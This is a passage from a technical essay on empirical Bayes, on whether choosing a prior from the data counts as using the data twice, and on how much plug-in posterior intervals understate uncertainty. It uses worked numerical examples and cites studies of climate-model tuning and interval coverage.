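Each factor is a genuine forecast. Dividing the first equation by p(past | γ) and writing out the average over θ gives

p(yₜ | past, γ) = ∫ p(yₜ | past, θ) [p(past | θ) p(θ | γ) / p(past | γ)] dθ

By Bayes' theorem, the bracketed term is the posterior for θ after the earlier observations. The factor is therefore the one-step-ahead predictive density of yₜ, evaluated at the observed value. Each observation is predicted using only earlier ones. Giannone and colleagues conclude that maximizing the marginal likelihood selects the hyperparameters with the best one-step-ahead forecasting record.

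If a forecaster fixes γ before seeing the data, the log marginal likelihood is the total log score of the resulting forecasts, so it gives a fair comparison between two values of γ chosen in advance. Nobody could have achieved the maximized value in real time, because the estimate of γ depends on the whole sample, so the "forecast" of the first observation comes from a prior that already reflects the last one. In regular problems with one hyperparameter and plenty of data, the maximum exceeds the log score at the true value of γ by about half a unit on average.

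The marginal likelihood also gives early forecasts full weight, even though they reveal little about how the model will forecast once it has the whole sample. Take two measurements of a single region, both equal to 1. With a prior variance of 1, the predictive densities are 0.220 for the first measurement and 0.300 for the second. With a prior variance of 10,000, they are 0.004 and 0.282. The vague prior's density is lower by a factor of 55 on the first measurement but by only 6% on the second. Lotfi and colleagues' central objection is that a vague prior can have a very low marginal likelihood and still lead quickly to a good posterior, so a higher marginal likelihood does not guarantee better predictions of new data.

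Regions, unlike quarters, have no natural order. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) raises this problem and points to a theorem in Fong and Holmes (2019), *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. If the order of the n observations carries no information, the log marginal likelihood equals, up to a factor of n, a cross-validation score. This score measures how well the model predicts held-out observations from the rest, averaged over every possible number of held-out observations, from one to all n, and every way of choosing them. About half of the weight therefore falls on predictions from less than half of the sample, and one term scores predictions made from the prior alone, which is why the result can be so sensitive to the prior. Both Fong and Holmes and Lotfi and colleagues suggest using part of the sample for training and scoring only the predictions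 for the rest.

A one-step score also doesn't directly measure how well a model forecasts growth two years ahead. The hyperparameters that forecast best over one quarter may not forecast best over eight.

### Flat priors, flat hyperpriors and estimated priors

Empirical Bayes can be described as Bayes with a flat prior only if the flat prior is on the hyperparameter. A flat prior on the parameters themselves has almost the opposite effect.

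A flat prior on each true deviation rules out shrinkage from the start, so the forecast for region 1 stays at 3. A flat hyperprior on τ² leaves the normal prior on the deviations in place and favours no particular value of τ² in advance. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(τ² | y) ∝ p(y | τ²)

so the marginal likelihood curve is also the posterior for τ², apart from its height. Its peak is at 0.5, the empirical Bayes estimate. But a hierarchical forecaster averages over the whole curve, which has a long tail towards large values of τ², and arrives at a forecast of about 1.5. An estimated prior puts τ² at exactly 0.5, with no spread, and the forecast is 1.0.

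Setting τ² to 100 to express uncertainty about τ² confuses the two levels of the model, because it fixes τ² at a single value. That value implies that regions typically differ by ten times the measurement noise, which is clearly inconsistent with these data.

Like any other flat prior, a flat hyperprior gives a result that depends on the scale on which it is flat. If the forecaster makes it flat in B between 0 and 1 instead of in τ², the forecast falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. If it is flat in log τ², there is no proper posterior, because the marginal likelihood levels off at 62% of its peak as τ² approaches zero, and log τ² extends to minus infinity, so the integral is infinite. Maximization has the advantage of giving τ² = 0.5 on every scale, but it ignores everything about the marginal likelihood except the location of its peak.

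### When the choice of prior is too free

So far the forecaster has chosen from a small set of normal priors with mean 0, shared by all ten regions. Suppose instead that region 1 gets its own prior variance. The estimate of that variance is the region's squared measurement minus 1, which is 8, and the region's forecast rises from 1.0 to 2.67. The prior variance now depends only on the measurement that the prior is supposed to shrink toward 0.

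Giving region 1 its own prior mean as well makes the method collapse. Giordano (2023), in *Can you use data to choose your prior?*, works through the case of one observation X with noise variance 1 and a prior N(μ, σ²). The marginal distribution of X is N(μ, 1 + σ²). Its density at the observed value is highest when μ = X, and it is then

1/√(2π(1 + σ²))

which is largest at σ = 0. The chosen prior puts all its weight on the observed value, so the posterior does too, and the analysis ends with complete certainty about θ.

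The same thing happens in any model. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it cannot exceed the maximum likelihood. A forecaster who may choose any prior can always reach that maximum by putting all the prior's weight on the maximum likelihood estimate. If each of the ten regions has its own free prior, the marginal likelihood is more than a thousand times higher than with the shared normal prior, and the forecast for region 1 becomes 3 ± 1.96. This forecast has the same centre as the flat-prior forecast but half its variance, and intervals built this way contain the next measurement only 83% of the time.

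Giordano concludes that someone has to restrict the class of priors before seeing the data, and that this restriction is itself a prior judgement. He would rather reserve the word "prior" for what comes before the data and think of empirical Bayes as estimating a larger model. Petrone and colleagues similarly warn against using maximization to choose a single parameter's prior from a family of bell-shaped priors whose centre and width are both free.

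Sharing the prior protects the ten regions because a single narrow prior cannot be centered on ten different values at once. This protection is incomplete, since when the measurements scatter no more than noise would, the estimate of τ² is zero and the plug-in posterior sets every true deviation to exactly 0. Something similar can happen when a forecaster estimates the prior probability that each candidate predictor belongs in a regression. Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2025), in *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration*, warn that the estimate can settle at 0 or 1. A predictor with a prior probability of 0 stays out of the model regardless of its own data. They consider this more serious than the loss of coherent updating because it should worry non-Bayesians too.

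The forecaster could also keep one prior for all regions but estimate its entire shape, as Robbins did. This requires much more from the data than estimating one variance. Suppose that three of the six regions with deviations of plus or minus 1 are above the norm and three are below. Among all possible shared priors, the one with the highest marginal likelihood then has just two points, with about 90% of its weight near 0 and 10% near 2.75. Under this prior, region 1 almost certainly belongs to the higher point, and its forecast is about 2.5, compared with 1.0 under the best normal prior. Yet the marginal likelihood of the two-point prior is only 2.6 times as high, which is very weak evidence for a change of that size. In effect, region 1 is a moderately unusual member of one population under the normal prior and a different kind of region under the two-point prior, and ten measurements are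 too few to show which description is right.

Large samples help, but some questions need impractically large ones. Efron (2014), in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation*, considers a case measured at 2.5 with noise variance 1 and asks how many parallel cases a statistician needs to bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. With no assumption about the shape of the prior, his example requires about 1,900 cases for the posterior mean and 187 million for the posterior probability that the true value is below zero. Fitting a smooth curve with a few coefficients to the distribution of the measurements reduces these numbers to roughly 200 and 150,000. Efron concludes that some such smoothing is usually necessary.

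Estimating only a variance avoids most of this noise, but the forecaster then depends on the prior's assumed shape and on grouping the right cases. Morris illustrates the risk of poor grouping with 18 baseball players, whose season averages he predicts from their first 45 times at bat. Shrinking each early average about two-thirds of the way towards the group mean predicts the season much better than the early average alone. Adding a new product's success rate to the group, or even a pitcher's batting average, would probably worsen the estimates for both the added case and the original players.

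## What counts as using the data twice

The measurement of 3 enters the empirical Bayes forecast for region 1 in two places. Its square contributes 9 to the sum of 15 that determines τ², and the formula then shrinks the same measurement by an amount that depends on τ². Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, object that this uses the same data twice. People apply that phrase to at least four practices, which go wrong in different ways, and more data fixes only some of the problems.

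### A definition

A measurement can appear twice in a formula without any harm. Double counting means letting the same observations enter an inference more than once as though they were separate evidence. The rule for combining two samples, y and z, shows what "separate" requires:

p(y, z | θ) = p(y | θ) p(z | y, θ)

If z is new and independent of y given θ, then p(z | y, θ) equals p(z | θ), and the analyst multiplies two likelihoods. If z is a copy of y, then y determines z, so p(z | y, θ) is 1 for every θ and z should not change the posterior. An analyst who double counts uses p(y | θ) instead of that 1.

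In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) describe the same mistake in comparing two rival hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so counting one piece twice squares its ratio. Evidence that favours a hypothesis by 9 to 1 then appears to favour it by 81 to 1. In Steele and Werndl's example, a detective suspects a rich visitor because of an earring and some strands of hair at the scene, then cites the same earring and hair as further evidence against her.

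This suggests checking an inference against the result of conditioning one joint distribution, for the sample y and everything unknown, on the sample once. If the two agree, the inference does not double count, however often y appears in the algebra.

### Reusing a posterior as a prior

With a flat prior, the posterior for region 1's true deviation is N(3, 1). Suppose the forecaster takes this as a new prior and multiplies it by the likelihood of the same measurement. The exponent becomes

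−½(θ₁ − 3)² − ½(θ₁ − 3)² = −(θ₁ − 3)²

which belongs to N(3, 1/2). The likelihood now enters squared. After m uses in all, the variance is 1/m, although the region still has only one measurement.

| Uses of the measurement | Posterior variance | 95% interval for θ₁ | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 to 4.96 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.61 to 4.39 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.02 to 3.98 | 67% |
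| 10 | 0.1 | 2.38 to 3.62 | 46% |

A larger sample does not fix this. With n measurements of the region, the correct posterior variance is 1/n, but using the data twice gives 1/(2n), so coverage stays at 83% for every n. Forecasts are less affected because most of their variance comes from measurement noise. Their variance is 1 + 1/(2n) when it should be 1 + 1/n. This lowers the forecast interval's coverage to 91% with one measurement and has almost no effect with a hundred.

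If the prior is informative, using the data twice also changes the forecast. With τ² = 1, using region 1's measurement twice raises the region's forecast from 1.5 to 2, because the prior is weighed against two measurements instead of one.

Forecasters who use data twice usually do so by accident, when they take a prior from someone who has already seen the sample, such as an expert who follows the published figures, or from an earlier study of overlapping data. If that study used 40 of the forecaster's 100 quarters, the posterior will be about as narrow as if there were 140 quarters. Steele and Werndl credit Frame and colleagues (2007) with a similar warning that the evidence may already have shaped the priors for a climate model's settings.

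### Estimating the prior and then treating it as known

Polson and colleagues set the hierarchical posterior beside the plug-in posterior. For region 1, with τ̂² as the estimate of τ² from all ten measurements, the two are

hierarchical: ∫ p(θ₁ | y₁, τ²) p(τ² | y) dτ²

plug-in: p(θ₁ | y₁, τ̂²)

In both, region 1's measurement helps to determine τ². The plug-in posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood only once. Its only error is that it omits the uncertainty about τ².

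In the ten-region example, the forecast is overconfident mainly because the forecaster treats a rough estimate of τ² as a known number, not because y₁ is used twice. Suppose the forecaster estimates τ² from the other nine regions only, so that y₁ is used once. The squares of those nine measurements sum to 6, and their average, 0.67, is less than the noise variance, so the estimate of τ² is zero. The forecast for region 1 is then 0 ± 1.96, even though the measurement there was 3, which is more overconfident than the forecast that used y₁ twice.

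The charge of double counting is right in one sense, because the plug-in forecaster is as sure of τ² as someone who had counted the same ten measurements infinitely many times. If a forecaster with a flat hyperprior counts the whole sample m times when learning about τ², the posterior for τ² is proportional to the marginal likelihood raised to the power m. The posterior's height at τ² = 0 is 62% of its peak for m = 1 and less than 1% for m = 10. As m grows, the posterior concentrates at τ² = 0.5.

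This error shrinks as the number of regions grows. Polson and colleagues, following I. J. Good, accept the plug-in as an approximation to the hierarchical posterior that works well when the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak, as it typically does with many groups. Measuring the same ten regions more precisely also reduces the error, because the prior then matters less, although τ² remains uncertain.

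They also complain that the answer depends on how the forecaster estimates the hyperparameter, as it did for region 1, where maximum likelihood and the James–Stein choice gave different answers. This is a real weakness, but it is not double counting. Hierarchical forecasts have a similar weakness because they depend on the hyperprior.

Adding another level to the model does not prevent double counting if the forecaster estimates the top level from the data and then holds it fixed. Polson and colleagues argue that the "Bayesian empirical Bayes" of Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025), which fits a very flexible prior by maximum marginal likelihood, therefore only moves the problem up a level.

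### Learning both levels from one sample

Hierarchical Bayes uses the data once, even though it learns τ² and the true deviations from the same ten measurements. Unlike empirical Bayes, it places a hyperprior on τ², which Gelman (2006) treats as a requirement in *Comment on Article by Browne and Draper*. The hyperprior completes the joint distribution, p(y | θ) p(θ | τ²) p(τ²), which the forecaster conditions on y a single time.

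The algebra shows where the apparent second use goes. Write "rest" for the other nine measurements. By Bayes' theorem, the two factors inside the hierarchical integral are

p(θ₁ | y₁, τ²) = p(y₁ | θ₁) p(θ₁ | τ²) / p(y₁ | τ²)

p(τ² | y) = p(y₁ | τ²) p(τ² | rest) / p(y₁ | rest)

Multiplying them cancels p(y₁ | τ²), which leaves

p(θ₁ | y) ∝ p(y₁ | θ₁) ∫ p(θ₁ | τ²) p(τ² | rest) dτ²

The integral is a prior for region 1 that depends only on the other nine regions and the hyperprior. Region 1's own measurement enters once, through its likelihood. The same holds for every other region.

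With a flat hyperprior on τ², the prior that the nine regions supply for region 1 has mean 0, variance 0.81 and longer tails than a normal distribution. Combining it with the measurement of 3 gives a forecast of about 1.5, whereas the plug-in forecast from the same nine regions was 0. The forecasts differ because the hierarchical forecaster never ruled out larger values of τ², which a measurement of 3 makes more plausible.

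### Centring or scaling the prior on the sample

Many analysts look at their data before they write down a prior. *Thinking About Your Priors in Bayesian Analysis* (2021) reports that most textbooks, if they discuss this at all, treat it as "technically not pure Bayesian". Analysts can have a good reason to look, such as checking the units. A prior with standard deviation 1 for a rate of change means something different if the file records time in seconds than if it records time in days.

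For a normal mean, we can calculate how much this double counts. Take n measurements of one region, with noise variance 1 and average ȳ, and centre the prior on that average with variance v. Reciprocals of variances add, so the posterior is

N(ȳ, 1/(n + 1/v))

A flat prior would give a variance of 1/n. Centring the prior on the sample therefore adds 1/v imaginary measurements, all equal to ȳ. That is one extra measurement if v = 1, and a hundredth of one if v = 100. *Can you use data to choose your prior?* suggests fixing the prior's width at a large value and using the data only to set its centre. With one measurement and v = 100, this makes the posterior variance 0.99 instead of 1, which is harmless.

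If the analyst keeps v fixed, the error fades as real measurements accumulate, because the number of imaginary ones stays the same. But if the analyst also takes the prior's width from the sample's standard error, then v = 1/n and the prior adds n imaginary measurements. The posterior is then exactly the one from using the whole sample twice, and the error remains however large the sample is.

Taking only the scale from the sample is milder, because it does not pull the estimate towards the sample average. Suppose the forecaster of the ten regions sets the prior variance to the average squared measurement, 1.5. Region 1's forecast is then 1.8, compared with 1.0 under the maximum-likelihood plug-in. The prior is too wide here, because 1.5 still includes the measurement noise. The forecaster has also ignored the uncertainty about the scale, as with any other plug-in. (The Minnesota prior for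 VARs takes some of its scales from the sample too.)

### Reporting accuracy on the data that chose the settings

A forecaster can also use the data twice by tuning a model's settings on past observations and then reporting its accuracy on those same observations. The posterior may still be sound, but the reported accuracy is too high because the forecaster chose the settings that did best on those observations.

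Suppose a forecaster compares twenty equally accurate model settings, with independent normal errors, over 40 past quarters. On average, the best-scoring setting's measured mean squared error will be about 37% below its true value. With 400 quarters, the gap is about 13%. For a fixed number of settings, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of quarters, but trying more settings widens it. In practice, different settings of one model make similar errors, so the gap is usually smaller.

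Quoting a maximized marginal likelihood as a forecasting record is a version of the same mistake. Many scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also test it, and this rule is most convincing here. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) rejects the rule in general but argues that cross-validation supports parts of it.

### Can data that tuned a climate model also support it?

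Climate models contain quantities that physics determines only loosely. One is the aerosol forcing, which measures how much small particles from industry and other human sources alter the Earth's radiation balance. Modellers often choose its value by fitting the model to observed temperatures, which they call calibration or tuning. Many climate scientists hold that those temperatures cannot then count as evidence for the model, as Randall and Wood (2007), quoted by Steele and Werndl, state explicitly.

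Steele and Werndl disagree, and their argument rests on the marginal likelihood. They treat a model with free parameters as a family M, with one member Mᵢ for each setting, so the marginal likelihood of the evidence E is a weighted average:

Pr(E | M) = Σ Pr(E | Mᵢ) Pr(Mᵢ | M)

In an invented example, models M and N have four settings each, and all eight settings are equally probable in advance. The evidence has probability 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 under the settings of M, and 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 under those of N. Within M, updating raises the probability of the first setting from 25% to 80%, which is calibration. The average probability of the evidence is 0.125 under M and 0.05 under N, so the same update favours M over N by 2.5 to 1, which is confirmation. The update does both without squaring any likelihood ratio.

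But a modeller who tunes each model to its best setting and then compares the fits gets 0.4 against 0.1, or 4 to 1. This repeats the plug-in error, because it treats the best setting as known in advance. Steele and Werndl's defence therefore covers averaging over the settings but not comparing the best fits.

This matters for one of Steele and Werndl's own examples, a study by Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) that compared climate models including both natural and human influences with models including only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann found the best-fitting version and tested the others against it. Every version that passed included natural influences and had an aerosol forcing between −1.5 and 0. Steele and Werndl recast this as Bayesian updating and suppose, for illustration, that the data are nine times as probable under the versions that passed as under the rest. The support for natural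 influences then depends on how much of the prior weight on models with both influences belongs to the versions that passed. If those versions hold half the weight, the data favour including natural influences by 5 to 1, but if they hold a tenth, by only 1.8 to 1.

Ordinary statistical methods also use one sample both to estimate a parameter and to test a hypothesis about it, as in every significance test of a regression coefficient. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, describe how Willett and colleagues (2007) estimated the response of atmospheric humidity to human influence from records for 1973 to 2003. The estimate differed significantly from zero, so the same records counted against a model with no human influence.

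The philosopher John Worrall defends the opposite rule. He holds that data used to fix a theory's free parameters support the resulting version over other versions but do not support the general theory. The rule fits the common intuition that the backward loops of the planets favour Copernicus's system over Ptolemy's. The loops follow from the basic geometry of Copernicus's system, while Ptolemy's followers had to adjust his system to reproduce them.

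Steele and Werndl show that Worrall's rule is correct in a special case. Their example compares two models with no error terms, each with three free parameters and equally probable settings. Three observations eliminate all but one setting in each model, so the observations are equally probable under both models and favour neither. A fourth observation of 10 then decides between the models, because one predicts exactly 10 and the other about 11.1. Once the models include random error, no observation eliminates a setting completely, and the data no longer divide cleanly into tuning data and testing data.

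Frisch (2014) defends a weaker version of the scientists' view in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*. He argues that under certain conditions, which climate modelling meets, successful prediction supports a model more than a fit achieved during construction does. Prediction can reveal good features of a model that are hard to detect in any other way. This is persuasive for large climate models, because the weighted average needs a list of settings with prior probabilities, and modellers who have adjusted a model for years rarely have one. If they would have kept adjusting until the model matched the record, a close match was likely whether or not the model was good.

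How closely modellers tune to the temperature record is disputed. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, challenged an article that said nearly every model had been calibrated "precisely" to twentieth-century records. It pointed out that one large set of models simulated warming over that century of anywhere from 0.25°C to 1.17°C, a range much too wide for precise tuning. Older projections give clearer evidence of how well models predict, because the models could not have been tuned to temperatures recorded later. *Climate Science* notes that projections from earlier generations of models tracked later warming reasonably well, although emissions and other influences never quite matched what the modellers had assumed.

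Steele and Werndl concede that modellers may already have discarded many candidate models because of the evidence. They respond by asking what probabilities the modellers would have assigned if they had not known that evidence.

### Making the prior after seeing the data

The blogger dynomight recommends the same exercise for everyday reasoning in a 2025 essay, *Good if make prior after data instead of before*. The example is whether there are aliens on Earth. Someone gives this a prior probability of 50% and then considers the evidence, which consists of blurry videos and pilots' reports but never a clear photograph. The evidence seems equally hard to explain with or without aliens, so the posterior is also 50%, which dynomight finds absurd. Splitting each hypothesis in two gives a different answer:

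| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, reliable witnesses | 41% | No | 0% |
| No aliens, unreliable witnesses | 9% | Yes | 90% |
| Aliens who leave clear evidence | 49% | No | 0% |
| Aliens who allow only blurry videos | 1% | Yes | 10% |

The prior probability of aliens is still 50%, but the likelihood has changed, because the evidence fits 9/50 of the prior weight on "no aliens" and only 1/50 of the weight on "aliens". Without the pilots' reports, dynomight would never have thought of these categories. So dynomight advises looking at the data to find the categories that matter, and then asking how probable they would have seemed without the data.

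A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a prior that depends on the data is not Bayesian, and that such double counting causes overconfidence. The commenter preferred to split the data or average over several models. In reply, dynomight said that the essay's rules were "designed to avoid the problems of double-counting".

By the definition above, dynomight is right as long as the 9% and the 1% are what the person would have said before seeing the reports. The person then uses the evidence once, in the likelihood, but uses it twice if the reports influenced those numbers. Someone who doubles the weight on unreliable witnesses to 18% because of the reports gets a 5% probability of aliens instead of 10%, and someone who applies the full 9-to-1 ratio a second time gets about 1%. Nobody can check whether the reports influenced the numbers, perhaps not even the person who chose them. The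 commenter expected a believer in aliens to choose a different split that suits that belief.

The commenter also argued that the procedure is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. With the essay's numbers, a bettor who knows that a revision is coming could sell the forecaster a bet that pays a dollar if there are aliens and is called off if no such reports appear. The forecaster would pay 50 cents for it, its value under the two-way model before any reports appear. If the reports do appear, the bettor buys the bet back at the revised price of 10 cents. A small side bet on whether the reports appear ensures that the forecaster loses money either way.

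dynomight agreed that the procedure is not optimal and said that only a full prior, stated in advance, would be. The commenter answered that a guaranteed loss is worse than a suboptimal choice, and that someone who kept the crude prior would avoid that loss. This is a fair criticism, but it concerns consistency over time and would apply even if the evidence were used only once. Consistency also has a drawback here, since keeping the crude prior means keeping the 50%.

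Another of the commenter's points is closer to double counting. After seeing the data, the essay's method gives one refined model a probability of 1 and every other refinement a probability of 0. Fixing τ² at its estimate has the same fault, and averaging over the alternatives again corrects it. The commenter added that a forecaster could have rejected the crude model before any reports arrived, because that model implied that such reports would not change anyone's mind.

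## How much confidence is overstated

A forecaster who treats an estimate of τ² as a known number reports intervals that are too narrow. For the ten regions, the intervals are much too narrow for a region's true deviation but only slightly too narrow for its next measurement.

### The variance that the plug-in omits

For a given τ², let m be the posterior mean of θ₁ and v its posterior variance. The expected value of θ₁² at that τ² is v + m². A hierarchical forecaster averages over τ², so the variance of θ₁ becomes

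Var(θ₁ | y) = E[v + m² | y] − (E[m | y])² = E[v | y] + Var(m | y)

This is the law of total variance, which also split a forecast's variance into observation noise and uncertainty about θ. Here E[v | y] is the average posterior variance, and Var(m | y) measures how much the posterior mean changes as τ² varies over its plausible values. A plug-in forecaster fixes τ² at one value, so m is constant and Var(m | y) is zero. Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026), in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, point out the same omission when a forecaster estimates the whole shape of the prior.

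In the ten-region model, m = (1 − B)y₁ and v = 1 − B, so

Var(θ₁ | y) = E[1 − B | y] + y₁² Var(B | y)

Putting numbers on this requires a hyperprior. Let B be uniform between 0 and 1. Its posterior density is then proportional to the marginal likelihood, B⁵ exp(−7.5B), over that range. Numerical integration gives B a mean of 0.656 and a variance of 0.0378. For region 1, with its measurement of 3,

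posterior mean = 3 × 0.344 = 1.03

posterior variance = 0.344 + 9 × 0.0378 = 0.685

The plug-in posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.333. Its mean almost equals the hierarchical posterior mean, and its variance almost equals E[v | y], so nearly all of the gap in variance comes from omitting Var(m | y). The plug-in standard deviation is 0.58 when it should be 0.83, about 30% too small. The plug-in 95% interval for region 1's true deviation runs from −0.13 to 2.13, but its probability under the hierarchical model is only 86%.

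If the hyperprior is flat in τ² instead of B, the posterior variance is 0.91. The plug-in standard deviation is then 39% too small, and the plug-in centre is also too low.

### True deviations and next measurements

A forecast of region 1's next measurement adds noise of variance 1 to both calculations. With B uniform, the standard deviation should be 1.298, and the plug-in forecaster reports 1.155, only about 11% too small. The gap is this small because observation noise makes up most of the variance in either case, and the plug-in forecaster gets the noise right. The plug-in 95% forecast interval, from −1.26 to 3.26, has 92% probability under the hierarchical forecast.

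The coverage studies described below concern latent quantities, such as the true effect of a neighbourhood, not future observations, so 70% coverage for true values doesn't imply 70% coverage for next year's figures. The noisier the future figure, the less of the error carries over to it. For the average of region 1's next four measurements, the noise variance falls to 0.25, and the plug-in standard deviation is 21% too small. For an average over many measurements, the shortfall approaches the full 30%.

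### Regions far from the norm

The omitted variance is y₁² Var(B | y), so it grows with the square of the region's distance from the prior mean. For a region measured at the prior mean, every value of B gives the same posterior mean, 0, so uncertainty about B hardly matters, but for region 1 a small change in B moves the posterior mean a long way.

| Measurement | Average variance, E[v \| y] | Omitted variance | Plug-in SD too small by, true deviation | Plug-in SD too small by, next measurement |
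|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.344 | 0 | 2% | less than 1% |
| 1 or −1 | 0.344 | 0.038 | 7% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 30% | 11% |

Region 1 accounts for 60% of the variance omitted across the ten regions. An average over regions therefore makes the plug-in look better than it is for Region 1, the region people are most likely to ask about.

The prior mean is known for the ten regions, but most forecasters have to estimate it too, and Morris lists this as a separate source of missing variance. Given B, the average of k measurements has variance 1/(Bk). The prior mean has weight B in the posterior mean, so the extra variance is B² × 1/(Bk) = B/k. With B = 2/3 and ten regions, that is 0.067 for every region, whatever its measurement.

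Even with a known τ², forecast intervals had low coverage for regions that truly differ from the norm, and intervals for the true deviations do much worse. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) shows that the coverage of these intervals approaches zero as the true value moves away from the prior mean. With τ² = 1, coverage is 99% for a true deviation of 0, 41% for a deviation of 3, and about 1% for a deviation of 5. Hoff notes that such outliers are often the groups of greatest concern, such as counties with high levels of household radon. Averaging over τ² does not fix this low coverage, because overconfidence about τ² does not cause it.

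### When the estimated variance is zero

The plug-in is most overconfident when the ten squares sum to less than 10. The estimate of τ² is then zero, so B is 1 and the plug-in posterior variance, 1 − B, is zero too.

Suppose region 1 had measured 1.9 instead of 3, with the other nine unchanged. The squares would sum to 9.61, and the estimate of τ² would be zero, its lowest possible value. A plug-in forecaster would then be certain that region 1 does not differ from the norm, while a hierarchical forecaster with a uniform prior on B would estimate its true deviation as 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.60. Here E[v | y] is 0.25 and Var(m | y) is 0.11, so the movement of the posterior mean is no longer the plug-in's main omission. The larger omission is now in v, because every other plausible value of τ² would give more variance than the plug-in does.

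With ten regions, the estimate of τ² is often zero when the true value is 0.5, and it is still zero in 11% of samples when the true value is 1. Morris's estimate of B avoids this by keeping the plug-in variance at 0.2 or more.

These zero-width intervals greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the true τ² is 0.5 and the forecaster repeats the exercise on fresh sets of ten regions. The model is correct, but the forecaster has to estimate τ² by maximum likelihood. The plug-in 95% intervals then contain the true deviation only about two-thirds of the time. Over the same samples, the plug-in 95% forecast intervals contain the next measurement about 93% of the time, because they still allow for noise even when the forecaster wrongly sets τ² to zero.

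### What statisticians knew early on

Morris (1977), in *Interval estimation for empirical bayes generalizations of Stein's estimator*, gave the lack of intervals as one reason few people used the James–Stein estimator. Morris warned in 1983 that the obvious remedy, taking intervals from the plug-in posterior, relies on having many units and is doubtful with few. Laird and Louis (1987), in *Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals Based on Bootstrap Samples*, proposed simulating new samples to account for uncertainty about the prior. Carlin and Gelfand (1990), in *Approaches for Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, called the plug-in intervals "naive" and wrote that they tend to be too short because they leave out the variability of the estimated hyperparameters. Hoff observes that applied researchers still typically ignore the problem.

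Shrinkage can still make intervals much shorter after the missing variance is put back. In his baseball example, Morris used intervals that allow for the estimated hyperparameters and widen for players with extreme early averages. They were 37% shorter than the classical intervals and contained the season averages of all 18 players, while the classical intervals missed one, Thurman Munson's. Munson started badly but finished at .318, which was above his classical interval of .046 to .304 and just inside his empirical Bayes interval of .152 to .320. One season of 18 players is weak evidence on coverage.

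### A prior of the wrong shape

So far the true deviations have come from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. If they don't, intervals can contain the true value less often than stated, even when the forecaster knows τ² exactly. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2022) proves that the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can then fall to 74%. This coverage, like the two-thirds above, is an average over both the true values and the noise.

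The figure of 74% comes from a case where shrinkage is almost complete. When τ² is tiny compared with the noise, the posterior mean stays very close to 0 whatever the measurement, and the interval is roughly 0 ± 1.96τ. Coverage is then the share of true deviations that lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean. For a normal distribution, that share is 95%. For other distributions, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that it is at least 1 − 1/1.96², or 74%. A distribution with 74% of its weight at 0 and 13% just beyond 1.96τ on either side reaches this limit. About three quarters of regions would then be identical, and the rest would deviate by more than 1.96τ, which has a probability of only 5% under the normal prior.

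The forecast of the next measurement would hardly be affected. In this extreme case the true deviations are tiny relative to the noise, so a forecast interval would still contain that measurement about 95% of the time.

With less shrinkage, the interval depends more on the region's own measurement and less on the prior's shape. Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that assuming the wrong shape lowers coverage by less than five percentage points if the weight on the unit's own measurement, 1 − B, is at least 0.3. The plug-in estimate of this weight for the ten regions is 0.33, just above the threshold. But the rule treats the weight as known, and ten regions give a very imprecise estimate of it.

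Their simulations help separate the effect of a wrong prior shape from the effect of estimating τ². They drew true values from six distributions, only one of them normal, at four signal-to-noise ratios, giving 24 designs. For each design, they built normal-prior intervals for 100, 200 or 500 units and repeated this 2,000 times. With known measurement noise and an estimated τ², the lowest coverage in any design was 79% for 100 units and 85% for 500. When they supplied the true τ² instead, it was 87% for 100 units and 86% for 500.

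Estimating τ² therefore accounted for up to about eight points of the shortfall in the worst cases with 100 units and almost none with 500. The remaining eight or nine points came from the prior's wrong shape, and adding units did not reduce them. A hierarchical forecaster who keeps the normal prior and averages only over τ² would have the same remaining shortfall, because every prior in that average has the wrong shape.

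Armstrong and colleagues also caution that average coverage is usually the wrong standard for someone interested in the unit with the highest measurement. Selecting that unit is harmless if the prior is right, as it was for region 1 with the correct τ², but if the prior is wrong, the errors can be concentrated in the units a forecaster selects.

### Priors made of a few points

A forecaster can avoid assuming a shape for the prior by using the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate, which is the prior with the highest marginal likelihood among all possible priors. This estimate always consists of separate points, even if the true distribution is smooth, so each plug-in posterior can put weight only on those same points. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, Kim and Sen (2026) describe this problem as a key obstacle to inference.

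The two-point prior that best fitted the ten regions, with one point near 0 and the other at 2.75, can produce odd intervals. For the regions measured at 0 or −1, the posterior puts more than 97.5% of its weight on the point near 0, so the 95% interval has zero width. For the regions measured at 1, the posterior probability of the upper point is about 4%, just enough to extend the interval to 2.75. Region 1's interval also ends at 2.75, so it excludes the value the office measured.

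Ignatiadis and Kankanala measured the consequences by simulation. They drew true values from four kinds of distribution, added noise of variance 1, and compared this plug-in with a hierarchical method that averages over many smooth priors. They ran each setting 1,000 times. The results below are for the middle of the three levels of spread they used for the true values. The error is the root mean squared error of the point estimates with 200 units.

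| True distribution | Error: plug-in | Error: hierarchical | Plug-in coverage, 200 units | Plug-in coverage, 1,000 units | Hierarchical coverage, 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.73 | 0.72 | 71% | 79% | 94% |
| Two points | 0.49 | 0.51 | 38% | 46% | 99% |
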